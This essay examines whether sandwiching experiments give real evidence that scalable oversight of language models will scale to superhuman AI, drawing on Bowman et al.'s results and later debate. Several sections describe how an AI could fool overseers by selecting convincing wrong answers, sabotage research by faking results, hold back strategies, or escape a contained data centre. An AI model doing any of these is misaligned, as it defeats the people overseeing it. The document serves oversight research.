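# Whether positive sandwiching results are weak evidence for overseeing superhuman AI

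## What sandwiching experiments show and what is inferred from them

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems in ways that keep working when the systems outperform their supervisors. Developers steer today's large language models mostly by having people rate or correct the models' answers, then training the models towards the answers people prefer. This works as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Somebody who supervises a weaker system can usually read what it did, find the fault and correct it, but nobody could do this with a system stronger than every expert. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) argues that this is the main difficulty, because overseers would have no ground truth if the faults could be too subtle for them to catch. Hubinger leads a team at the AI developer Anthropic that stress-tests methods of alignment,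 the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

Researchers cannot directly test a method of supervising an AI system whose work nobody can judge, because nobody could tell whether the method had succeeded. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* gives this as the reason for using a substitute, in the hope that the results will generalise to the real tasks. The substitute is a sandwiching experiment, in which researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less able group supervises the model, and the more able group then checks the outcome.

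In a positive result, overseers (the people or models who supervise) do clearly better with a given procedure than without it, or better than the model alone. Researchers disagree about how much they can infer from such a result about AI that surpasses every expert, and they already disagreed before anyone had run the first experiment.

### The design

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. Her main example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of medical text, but also on outdated studies, debunked claims and the opinions of strangers on social media, and its answer to a question about an illness might draw on any of these. As a result, the advice it gave fell short of the best advice it could give. Cotra wanted to know how people who know less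 about medicine than the model could get that better advice from it, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

She contrasted this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Its superiority doesn't make it as hard to supervise, because a simple rule determines who won and the program can train on the result. Cotra called tasks without such a rule, like giving medical advice, "fuzzy" and thought they were the useful ones to practice on. Similarly, she suggested that people who cannot code supervise a model that writes software, and that people who barely know French supervise a translation model.

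Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a detailed experimental design with three parties:

- **Expert evaluators** have all the knowledge they need to judge the work, and they judge it in good faith. They take part only at the end.
- **The model** has most or all of the knowledge that the task requires but does not reliably apply it. When people simply ask it for answers, it scores well below the experts.
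- **Non-expert participants** understand what the task is and make an honest effort, but lack some skill or knowledge without which they cannot do the task or check the model's attempts at it.

In the medical case, the experts are clinicians. The non-experts have no medical training and are not allowed to consult a clinician or a medical textbook.

The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to perform reliably, and continue until they are convinced they have succeeded. For instance, they might ask the same medical question in many forms and accept only the answers that the model gives repeatedly, with consistent and sensible reasons. The experts then examine the result and compare it with the behaviour of a model they supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the protocol, the fixed procedure by which overseers use AI help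 to reach a judgement, and have the non-experts try again. They stop when they can say whether any protocol of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such protocols fail and how much harm the failures would do.

The purpose of sandwiching is to make the outer loop unnecessary. Overseers of a superhuman system would have no experts to check their work, so they need a protocol that gives the right outcome on the first attempt. In a sandwiching experiment, researchers can find out whether a protocol would have done so.

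Bowman and colleagues use "misaligned" in a modest sense. They count a system as capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as further training on a reasonable number of good examples, makes it perform well. They count it as misaligned if it is capable but still does badly when simply asked to do the task. The reason for the poor performance doesn't matter, so a model that rambles and a model that deceives on purpose both qualify. Most of the argument over what sandwiching can establish depends on the difference between these two cases.

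### The standard positive result

Bowman and colleagues also ran the first experiment that followed this plan. The experiment is now dated, since the assistant was a 2022 model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), but people on both sides still use it as evidence.

They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists of exam questions at school, university and professional level, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes for each question. The overseers are at a disadvantage on MMLU because they lack facts that the model learned in training, and on timed QuALITY only because they don't have time to finish the story, which the model has in full. Researchers call this second kind of gap between overseer and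 model an information asymmetry.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five participants for each task. Without the assistant's help, one person in each group far outscored the other four, with 84% against their average of 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Both also beat the model's best score, so Bowman and colleagues excluded them, reasoning that someone who already outperforms the model does not meet the design's definition of a non-expert. The results therefore rest on four people per task, who each answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then a separate 100 without it.

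The protocol was plain conversation. Participants could ask the assistant anything they liked, and could wipe the conversation and start again if they suspected that it had committed itself to a falsehood. On average they exchanged about 11 turns with it per question on MMLU and about 6 on QuALITY. They then chose an answer and stated how confident they were. Bowman and colleagues reported these accuracies:

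| Condition | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain question | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Human with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Humans with model, vote weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert estimate | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a scoring model picked the attempt it rated highest. Individuals using the assistant scored about ten points higher than this method on each task. Without the assistant, the same people had scored 18 points lower on MMLU and 28 points lower on QuALITY.

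Luck is an unlikely explanation, since with a sample of 100 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of at most about four points. But four people are a small sample of overseers, and people using the assistant still scored well below the expert estimates. On MMLU, the model's best score was 24.4 points below the expert estimate, and a person with the assistant closed 9.8 points of that gap, or 40%. On QuALITY, the share was 37%. The expert figures are also rough. The MMLU figure is a hypothesis about what a committee of specialists would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from teams of readers with no time limit.

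The cause of the gain is also open to dispute. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that participants on MMLU were partly answering questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

### What the experiment left out

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the full design in two ways. They kept the model static, letting participants talk to it but not retrain it or look inside it, whereas Cotra had pictured non-experts shaping the model itself. They also replaced the experts with an answer key, which limited the experiment to questions with one agreed answer. They thought that keeping the model static weakened the experiment only slightly. If people can reliably get good answers from a model through conversation, developers can later use those answers to train it, so a success under this restriction would be nearly as strong as one without it.

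The experiment also departed from the full sandwiching design by showing participants the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues wanted people to notice which strategies worked and to try more of them. Overseers of a superhuman system would have no such feedback, and would have to decide for themselves when a method was reliable enough to use. The full design is meant to test that decision, but participants here did not have to make it. The feedback does not seem to have inflated the scores by much, since accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

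They gave six reasons for not concluding that plain conversation would be good enough for overseeing more capable systems. The relaxations and the revealed answers are two of them. The others are:

- Conversation may draw out only part of what a model knows. Other incentives, or tools for examining a model's internals, might draw out more.
- Leaving out the two strongest participants makes it harder to see cases in which the assistant fails to help anyone.
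- Participants sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence.
- Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so training had to some extent prepared the model for this very task.

They made the more limited claim that present models can help people with questions that neither could answer well alone, and that it is therefore practical to study scalable oversight now. To support a larger claim, they wrote, non-experts would have to get the inner loop right on the first attempt, over a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models. One experiment with one model is only the start of that work. Even if all of it succeeded, the researchers would conclude only that the techniques were likely to be adequate for superhuman systems "in some important ways".

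### From the sandwich to superhuman AI

In 2021, Cotra had already considered the case where no group of humans is more capable than the model. If a model picks stocks better than any analyst, for example, no more capable group can judge whether its overseers have got the best out of it. She said she was very unsure what to do then, but her starting assumption was that techniques that work in sandwiching experiments have a good chance of continuing to work.

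She attached conditions to this. The tools that help the overseers must not contain the experts' own knowledge, and similar tools must have worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability. If these conditions were met, she saw no particular reason why the techniques should fail once models moved from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them.

The argument from continuity has some force. Experimenters lose their means of checking a model's answers once it surpasses the best human experts, but the protocol need not stop working there. If a method has helped weak overseers supervise a middling model and middling overseers supervise a strong one, it would be odd for it to fail at exactly that point. But this argument applies only to models slightly better than the best experts, and doesn't show whether the method would work on models far better than any human.

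Cotra also suggested ways of checking that go beyond sandwiching. Researchers could train one stock-picking model on the judgements of professional analysts and another on those of ordinary people, giving both groups the best available AI help. If the help works, the overseer's expertise should stop mattering and the two models should behave alike. Researchers could also compare a model trained on overseers' judgements with one trained on what the market later did. This second comparison is more reliable, since analysts and ordinary people could agree because the same errors had misled both groups.

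Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone, commented on a draft of the proposal. He wrote that Cotra's assumption was the kind of thought that needs very careful hedging. He posed three questions to anyone who would extrapolate from a successful experiment, each about a condition that holds in the experiment but might not hold outside it.

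1. **The AI cannot model people in detail.** Experimenters test the protocol on a system below the level at which it could represent human psychology closely. A system above that level might work out which arguments will persuade a particular overseer, true or false.
2. **The experiment applies little optimisation power.** Optimisation here means the search for outputs that score well. An overseer who judges ordinary answers soundly may do badly when a much more powerful search turns up the rare answers that she wrongly approves.
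3. **The environment stays the same.** Training and testing present the same kinds of situation. A system that has grown smarter since its training may change the world it acts in, and so meet situations in which nobody has tested the protocol.

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list such conditions when they report a success. He spoke of five but named only these three, followed by "and so on". Elsewhere in his comments he saw merit in the work, because people who are hard to fool can check whether a method protects people who are easy to fool, provided researchers do not try too many times or use too capable a system. The limit on repeated attempts is relevant to the outer loop, because a team that keeps revising its protocol until the experts approve may end up with one that suits this task and these experts and little else.

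All three of his conditions held in the experiment that Bowman and colleagues published the following year. Participants could often expose the assistant's errors by resetting the conversation and asking about each answer choice separately, which suggests that the assistant did not have a close grasp of its overseers' psychology. No one trained it on the participants' verdicts, so nothing pushed it towards answers that would fool them. Nothing it said could affect which questions came next. The paper's six stated reasons for caution include the absence of further training and the familiar format of the questions, but not the assistant's limited ability to model its overseers.

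In 2025, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher who had worked at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, made a bolder version of Cotra's inference in a comment on Hubinger's essay. He compared alignment to a proof by induction, with each generation of aligned AI helping people align the next, which is only slightly smarter. The argument requires evidence that a single step works. Garriga-Alonso wrote that the sandwiching paper had tested the step and that "it worked wonderfully".

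The experiment does not support that conclusion. It contained only one assistant, which was the source of both the help and the errors. No trusted, weaker model helped supervise a stronger one. Hubinger replied that the gap between successive models may grow, which would make each step harder than the last, and that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch problems. Garriga-Alonso then conceded that a proper test of sandwiching would probably have to wait for superhuman models, unless researchers could make do with weak models overseeing slightly stronger ones, but he remained generally optimistic.

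### The critics' argument

Put together, the objections make an argument in four steps:

1. The reported scores are averages. They give the share of ordinary questions on which overseers were right, and leave open what happens on the inputs most likely to fool them.
2. The tasks were favourable. Overseers brought useful knowledge or skills of their own, and the questions had clear answers.
3. The models were cooperative. None was trying to mislead its overseers or to hide what it could do.
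4. Therefore a success was likely whether or not the protocol would work on superhuman AI.

Sandwiching experiments measure average performance, and a protocol could raise the average while still letting through the few errors that matter most. Overseers might also succeed by supplying what the model lacks, which may not be possible when the system is better than they are at everything. Or they might succeed because the model makes honest mistakes and corrects them when challenged, which may not happen when the system is working against them.

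The argument also assumes, not always explicitly, that superhuman systems will differ from the tested ones in these respects. Someone who expects training to keep producing cooperative models can accept the third premise as a description of the experiments and still reject the conclusion, because they would consider a cooperative model the right kind to test. Much of the disagreement about sandwiching is about what future AI will be like, which the experiments cannot settle.

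### How far one success should move an opinion

The conclusion of the argument is about probability, and the likelihood ratio makes it exact. This is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that a protocol would scale, meaning that it would still work on superhuman AI:

likelihood ratio = P(success, if the protocol would scale) ÷ P(success, if it would not)

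Suppose that before the experiment a researcher thinks the protocol has a 30% chance of scaling. She gives a protocol that would scale a 90% chance of passing the test, not higher, because small samples or weak models can make even a good method fail. She gives one that would not scale a 70% chance, because the task is favourable and the model is cooperative. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3.

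The protocol passes. The probability that it would scale and pass was 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that it would pass but not scale was 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Her estimate that it scales therefore rises from 30% to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.49), or about 36%. The inputs are illustrative, not measured, but the small increase shows what critics mean by weak evidence.

The estimate is more sensitive to the bad protocol's chance of passing than to the good protocol's. If the good protocol were certain to pass, so that 0.9 became 1, the estimate would rise only to 38%. If the good protocol's chance stayed at 0.9 and the bad protocol's fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the ratio would be 3 and the estimate 56%. The disagreement is therefore about how often a protocol that would fail on superhuman AI would still pass a sandwiching test. Favourable tasks and cooperative models are reasons to think it would pass often.

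The final estimate also depends on the starting estimate, which is specific to a particular protocol. Bowman and colleagues called plain conversation a trivial baseline and did not expect it to be the most fruitful approach. A reader who gave it a 5% chance of scaling would end up at about 6%, using the same two probabilities.

Even if positive sandwiching results are weak evidence, it does not follow that they are no evidence or that the research is worthless. They would be no evidence only if the likelihood ratio were exactly 1, meaning that success was equally probable whether or not the protocol would work on superhuman AI. That is hard to believe of most protocols, because a method that cannot help overseers with an honest model of modest ability is unlikely to help them with a stronger one, and a success at least rules out that early failure. Whether the research is worth doing is a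 separate question. An experiment that barely changes anyone's estimate may still be worth running, and Cotra's own case rested largely on practical experience and tools.

### Where researchers stand

Some of the people closest to this work agree that the decisive test has not taken place. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman yet. People could still read and understand what the models produced, he explained, and current methods depend on that at nearly every stage. He called overseeing systems whose actions people no longer understand an unsolved problem. He also reported that his team had spent much of 2025 applying scalable oversight to hard fuzzy tasks, the kind for which Cotra devised sandwiching, and had made little progress.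 The team does not know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels do not benefit from the model's reasoning.

Hubinger had said much the same in November 2025, answering "no, not really" when asked whether the field had encountered the problem of overseeing systems smarter than people. He said reviewers sometimes needed AI help with transcripts because they were long, not because the model was doing something humans couldn't understand. Early in 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that both men held this view about that winter's models.

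Leike and Hubinger have different plans for aligning superhuman AI. Leike thinks people can leave the alignment of a superintelligence to a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research, provided they can trust it with the work. Human researchers could follow what such a model was doing, since alignment research is their own field. Under that plan, a positive sandwiching result has to generalize only to roughly human-level systems, which is close to the short step Cotra had in mind. Hubinger also supports handing research to models, but he expects that people may still have to do much of the hard part, and that aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of it. He wants oversight methods that can scale without any ground truth to correct them. A sandwiching experiment can test such a method only by withholding an answer that somebody already has.

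Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that baseline methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he had expected, although researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. But he also expects a lot to start breaking once models are "qualitatively very superhuman".

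## Average accuracy and worst-case failure

The critics' first premise, that sandwiching experiments report averages, rests on the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. Each has an exact definition. Let P(x) be the probability that a case x comes up in ordinary use, and e(x) the probability that the overseer misjudges it. Then:

average-case error = the sum of P(x) × e(x) over all cases

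worst-case error = the largest e(x) among all cases that could come up

Suppose 1,000 kinds of case are equally common, and an overseer always judges 999 of them correctly and always gets the last one wrong. Her average accuracy is 99.9% and her worst-case accuracy is zero. Only the average depends on how often each kind of case comes up. A system that influences which cases reach her can therefore lower her average towards zero, without any change in her ability, by sending her more of the kind she gets wrong.

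An overseer with high average accuracy can still fail badly for several reasons. The test sample may be too small to include her rare errors, or a few of her errors may cause most of the harm. The system she oversees may also find the cases she misjudges, either by searching for them or because training leads it to them.

### Rare errors and small samples

Suppose a participant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment had answered all 100 of her assisted questions correctly. If her true error rate is p, the probability of that score is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. Even a perfect score would therefore rule out only error rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same bound to safety tests of AI models. A developer needs 299 trials without harm to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and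 by the same arithmetic, ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The bound holds only if the questions are independent random draws from the mix of cases the overseer will face later, and if the graders notice every error. Bowman and colleagues drew their questions at random, so the bound would apply to further questions from the same set, but not to other kinds of work. Their four participants answered the same 100 questions, and a question that misleads one person may well mislead all four, so the 400 answers are not independent tests.

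An error rate that a test is likely to miss can still produce many errors in use. An overseer who errs once in 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of getting through 100 questions without a mistake, but over 10,000 decisions she will make about 10. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate in the same way to get an expected number of incidents. This calculation requires only that the average rate stays the same. The errors need not be independent, so the ten might be spread out or all come on the same day.

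Kaur's figures also help identify when a clean result is good evidence. A test of 520 prompts is only 1.3 times as likely to produce no harmful output if the true harm rate is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%, a likelihood ratio about as weak as the one in the previous section's worked example. If the choice is between 0.5% and 1%, the ratio is nearly 14. A modest sandwiching experiment can therefore give strong evidence that a protocol does not fail often, but almost none that it fails extremely rarely. Plain conversation with the assistant did not achieve even a low failure rate, since participants were wrong about a quarter of the time. The objection about rare errors will matter more for better protocols.

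Researchers can learn something about rare failures without collecting millions of cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. They estimated each test query's probability of producing an unwanted response, even if it had not yet produced one, and extrapolated from the ten highest estimates. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

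A similar method might work for the errors of an AI judge, because researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times. It would be much harder with human judges, who remember their earlier answers. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and a system that learns to present different cases would break that assumption.

### Costly errors and misplaced confidence

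An accuracy score gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose one overseer makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and each mistake does one unit of harm. Another makes five mistakes in 1,000 decisions, but one does 1,000 units of harm and the other four do one unit each. The second overseer is more accurate, at 99.5% against 98%, yet her mistakes do 1,004 units of harm against 20. This comparison assumes that harms add up and that each can be given a number. Wrong answers to the MMLU and QuALITY questions had no such harms attached, so the experiment could not show whether assisted overseers make their mistakes where mistakes matter least.

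Serious mistakes would be less of a problem if overseers knew which of their judgements were doubtful, because they could seek a second opinion before acting on the important ones. Bowman and colleagues had participants give one of five confidence levels with each answer, and combined the four participants' answers into a team vote. When the team vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

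The team cast most of its votes with maximum confidence, 84 out of 100 on MMLU and 89 out of 100 on QuALITY. Accepting only these votes would have raised accuracy from 78% to 81% on MMLU and from 86% to 88% on QuALITY. Those percentages imply 16 mistakes among the most confident votes on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY. If the confidence had been justified, the team would have made about one on each task, and chance can't explain so large a difference. The team made 22 and 14 mistakes in all, so about three quarters of its errors came with maximum confidence.

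The voting rule probably accounts for some of this. It multiplies the probabilities that the participants gave to each answer, which is sound only if their mistakes are independent, but all four were talking to the same assistant. If two people each assign the same answer a probability of 80%, multiplying and rescaling brings the team to 98%.

Individual participants on MMLU became worse at judging their own reliability. With the assistant's help, their average confidence rose by 26 points, from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose by only 18 points. Their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, doubled from 6 to 12 points, whereas on QuALITY it fell from 17 to 7. A likely reason is that people on QuALITY could search the story for the passages the assistant quoted, but on MMLU they had nothing to check its claims against. Supervising superhuman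 AI would probably resemble the MMLU task in this respect.

One of the published conversations shows how a careful participant could still go wrong. The question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant reset the conversation and asked about the styles separately, as others had done to expose errors. The assistant rejected the correct answer, authoritarian leadership, and the participant chose democratic leadership. Asking again can expose a mistake that changes between conversations. Here the assistant favoured the democratic style in one conversation and a "participative" one in another, but never supported the correct answer.

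Bowman and colleagues expected that training people to state their confidence accurately would help, but did not test this. Their data show that untrained people's confidence was a poor guide under this protocol, but not whether training would make it a good one.

### Errors that search and training find

So far, the overseer has encountered difficult cases by chance. They no longer arise by chance if a system can produce many answers and submit the most convincing one.

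Suppose 1% of wrong answers fool a judge. A system that submits a random wrong answer will fool her 1% of the time. If the system can generate 100 wrong answers and tell which would convince her, it fails only when none would. The probability of that is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the system fools her about 63% of the time. It fools her about 10% of the time with 10 answers and almost 100% with 1,000, even though her accuracy on randomly chosen answers stays the same.

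The 63% figure depends on the system being able to predict her verdicts, and on her verdicts on the 100 answers being independent of each other. If all 100 answers are versions of the same argument, she will see through all of them or none, and the figure stays at 1%. If the system deliberately varies its answers to exploit her different weaknesses, the figure could be higher than 63%. The calculation shows how large the effect of selection can be, but it doesn't predict what any particular system will achieve.

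Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. If a second judge were fooled by 1% of wrong answers, independently of the first, the chance that at least one of the 100 answers would fool both would be about 1%. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cautions that an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool the same judge again, and other judges too. A second judge adds nothing if the same 1% of wrong answers fool every judge.

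This can happen even if the system doesn't intend to fool anybody. Training a model on a judge's verdicts reinforces whatever she approved, including the errors she missed. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found evidence of this problem in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, then had human experts re-examine a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of the answers wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight.

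This pattern can arise even if the checker is equally reliable on every problem. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only 1% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. An overseer's good record on tasks that a model usually gets right may therefore be weak evidence of how far to trust her approval on tasks that it usually gets wrong.

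In the study by Rao and colleagues, two language models also re-examined the accepted answers. In the group where the experts found 49% wrong, the models found only 24% and 13%, so relying on either model would have underestimated the errors by half or more. This matters for scalable oversight because many of its protocols use AI to help check AI.

### Where a good average is enough

Good average performance can be enough when no single mistake does much harm and developers keep correcting the system. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano develops this argument in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They then care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it.

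When each decision matters very little, developers do not have to anticipate the cases that will cause trouble. They train the system on the decisions that actually come up. The system may handle a new kind of case badly until retraining catches up, but the harm from these lapses stays small.

Christiano's goal is that a system's total loss, compared with an aligned system, should grow no faster than ρ × k × √T, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, k is the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. With ρ = 1 and k = 10, and ignoring the constant factor, the bound is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and 10,000 after a million, or 0.01 per decision. The bound on the average loss therefore falls as the system runs longer. But if ρ × k is close to everything that people have at stake, the bound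 is useless, because the system could do irreparable damage before training corrected it.

The argument has several requirements:

- **Retraining must keep up.** AI systems must be unable to corrupt the training process, or take control of resources, before retraining changes their behaviour.
- **Training must find the better behaviour.** Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for simpler learning problems, but not for neural networks. Christiano expected something similar to hold for them, and thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with that.
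- **The objective must be right.** His derivation starts by assuming that developers can work out exactly how good each decision is.

The reply is a limited defense of sandwiching because it requires a correct objective. If an overseer consistently approves a certain kind of wrong answer, training on fresh data will not remove that error and may make it more common. Low stakes make rare, serious errors less worrying, but they do not protect against errors that training reinforces. Average accuracy would be enough only if researchers measured it on the trained system's answers, but Bowman and colleagues measured it on a model that did not change during the experiment. Christiano himself warned that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong by deteriorating in many small steps that people cannot understand.

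Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, built a fuller argument on Christiano's idea. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. They train the agent through debate, in which AI advocates argue opposite answers before a judge. The case consists of four claims:

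1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate below a limit, ε, while it is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Under the fourth claim, a low average error rate is enough for safety. Buhl and colleagues suppose that successful sabotage takes a certain number of bad actions in one run, and they cautiously treat every error as the most harmful action a hostile system could take. For illustration, suppose a run contains 1,000 actions and ε is 1 in 1,000, so the agent makes one error per run on average. If one bad action is enough for sabotage, the chance of sabotage is 63% per run. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and the errors are independent, the chance falls to about one in nine million.

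It matters a great deal whether the errors are independent. An agent that made ten errors together in every tenth run, and none in the others, would have the same average error rate, but its chance of success would be 10%. Resetting the data centre stops errors from adding up across runs, but they can still cluster within a run.

The claims about training depend on separate assumptions. Developers must have evidence that the agent is not holding back strategies that training would reward. The debate must not let an advocate win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. Human judges must also make no large systematic errors, which will not cancel out over the course of training as random errors should. To test the judges, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but they acknowledge that the results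 might not carry over to questions nobody can check.

In low-stakes settings, sandwiching results could be useful evidence about the judges, and the judges' average scores would be the right thing to measure. These settings are important because, Buhl and colleagues think, early, carefully contained systems might do essential alignment research in them. That is close to the work Leike hopes to hand over to models. But Buhl and colleagues describe their argument as "not strong with current techniques".

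### Actions that nobody can undo

The reply from low-stakes settings does not extend to irreversible actions. If an agent escaped from its data centre, the developers could not retrain the escaped copy, however well it had behaved in its previous 10,000 decisions. Buhl and colleagues accept that their fourth claim fails by definition in such cases, since one error is enough. The third also fails, because developers cannot wait for a mistake and then train it away. They would need another reason to believe that the system will behave as well in deployment as it did in training. Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

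They suggest that the system could propose many possible actions and have each one checked through debate before carrying any out. They consider this a partial remedy at most, and relying on a fallible judge to choose among many proposals could bring back the selection problem. They also find it plausible that people make fewer errors where errors would be severe, and that the remaining errors would therefore do little harm. A sandwiching experiment could test this if its questions differed in how much harm a wrong answer would do.

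Testing more ordinary cases will not resolve the question of worst-case failure. Showing that a system takes a disastrous action in fewer than one in a million decisions would require about three million trials without one, and even those would be of little use if the system could choose when to take such an action. Some researchers therefore propose training versions of the model that will be overseen to defeat the oversight process, then testing the process against them. This would remove the need to extrapolate from weaker models.

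## Favourable tasks and overseers who already knew the answer

The critics' second premise is that the tasks suited the protocols researchers tried on them. Every experiment simplifies something, so pointing out a simplification doesn't show that the evidence is weak. A feature of the task weakens the evidence only if it helps people pass the test with a protocol that would fail on superhuman AI.

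Five features of Bowman and colleagues' experiment could have had this effect. The questions were multiple choice with undisputed answers, and questions of that type were common in the model's training data. Participants saw the right answer after each question, and the analysis left out the two most able participants. On one of the two tasks, participants lacked only the text the questions were about.

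### How much each feature helped

The multiple-choice format probably helped, because the right answer was listed with three wrong ones and participants could ask the assistant about each option in turn. Someone supervising open-ended work has no such list, and may have to notice something the system left out. The participants also never had to decide what counts as a good answer. Doctors mostly agree on what good medical advice looks like, but people disagree about the standards for judging answers to moral and political questions.

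The familiar format may exaggerate the team's advantage over unassisted people, but not obviously its advantage over the model alone. If training had made the assistant unusually good at exam questions, it would have scored higher with or without a human partner.

The effect of revealing the answers is harder to rule out. Scores hardly rose between the first and second halves of the work, which suggests that participants learned little about how to question the assistant. But they may have learned within the first ten or twenty questions how often it was right, and so how far to defer to it, which a comparison of the two halves would miss.

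Excluding people because they scored well without help tends to exaggerate the benefit of help, because it removes anyone who did well by luck from the baseline. Here, though, the two excluded people scored 27 and 40 points above the others, far more than luck could explain. A bigger concern is that the remaining participants, although non-experts as a group, already knew the answers to many of the questions. They answered 57% of the MMLU questions correctly without help, when guessing among four options would have given 25%.

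### Complementary skills

An overseer and a model have complementary skills when each has knowledge or abilities that the other lacks. Together they can then score higher than either would alone, even if neither supervises the other.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 57 of 100 questions, and knows which 57 they are. She answers those herself and accepts the model's answers to the other 43. If half of the model's answers are correct, the team scores about 78%, even though she has not judged any claim that she could not already judge.

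The model does not have to be stronger than the overseer. If it would have been right on 62% of the questions she knows, it also scores 57% alone, yet together they reach 78%.

Let h be the share of questions the person knows, a the model's accuracy on those questions, and b its accuracy on the rest. Leaving guesses aside:

team's score = h + (1 − h) × b

advantage over the model alone = h × (1 − a)

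advantage over the person alone = (1 − h) × b

In the example, her advantage over the model is 0.57 × 0.38, or about 22 points. If the model were right on 95% of the questions she knows, her advantage would be about 3 points, and if it knew everything she knows, she would have none. She could then do better than the model only by catching its mistakes on questions she can't answer. Overseeing a superhuman system requires this, but her strategy doesn't include doing so.

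The advantage can also become negative. Suppose she is wrong on 3% of the questions she thinks she knows the answer to, and the model is wrong on only 1% of them. Each time she overrules the model, she is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one, and the team scores about one point below the model.

By contrast, her advantage over her own unassisted score grows from about 21 points to 41 if the model's accuracy on the questions she doesn't know rises from 50% to 95%. A result that counts as positive because assisted people beat unassisted people will therefore look better as models improve, even if the people only defer to the model.

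Participants who deferred to the assistant only when they didn't know the answer would have scored close to the real MMLU result. Unassisted participants scored 57.2%, which implies that they knew about 43% of the answers if they guessed at random among the four options on the rest. The assistant also scored 57.2% when asked plainly. If it was equally accurate on the 57% of questions they didn't know, deferring to it on those would have raised their score to 75.6%. Participants with the assistant scored 75.4%.

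The close match is partly a coincidence. Real people have partial knowledge and are unsure what they know, and the model probably also does worse on the questions they find hard. But the calculation shows that participants could have reached their score without evaluating any of the assistant's arguments.

Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on human–AI teams (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) that fits the same account. When people were better than the AI system, the team usually outperformed both, but when the system was better, the team usually did worse than the system alone. On average, teams lost accuracy on decisions and gained on creating content, and overseeing a model's answers mostly involves making decisions.

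### Conversation length in the first experiment

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the conversations from the original experiment. Bowman and colleagues also gave them data from a replication that used a stronger model. If the benefit came from cross-examining the assistant, one might expect longer conversations to produce better answers.

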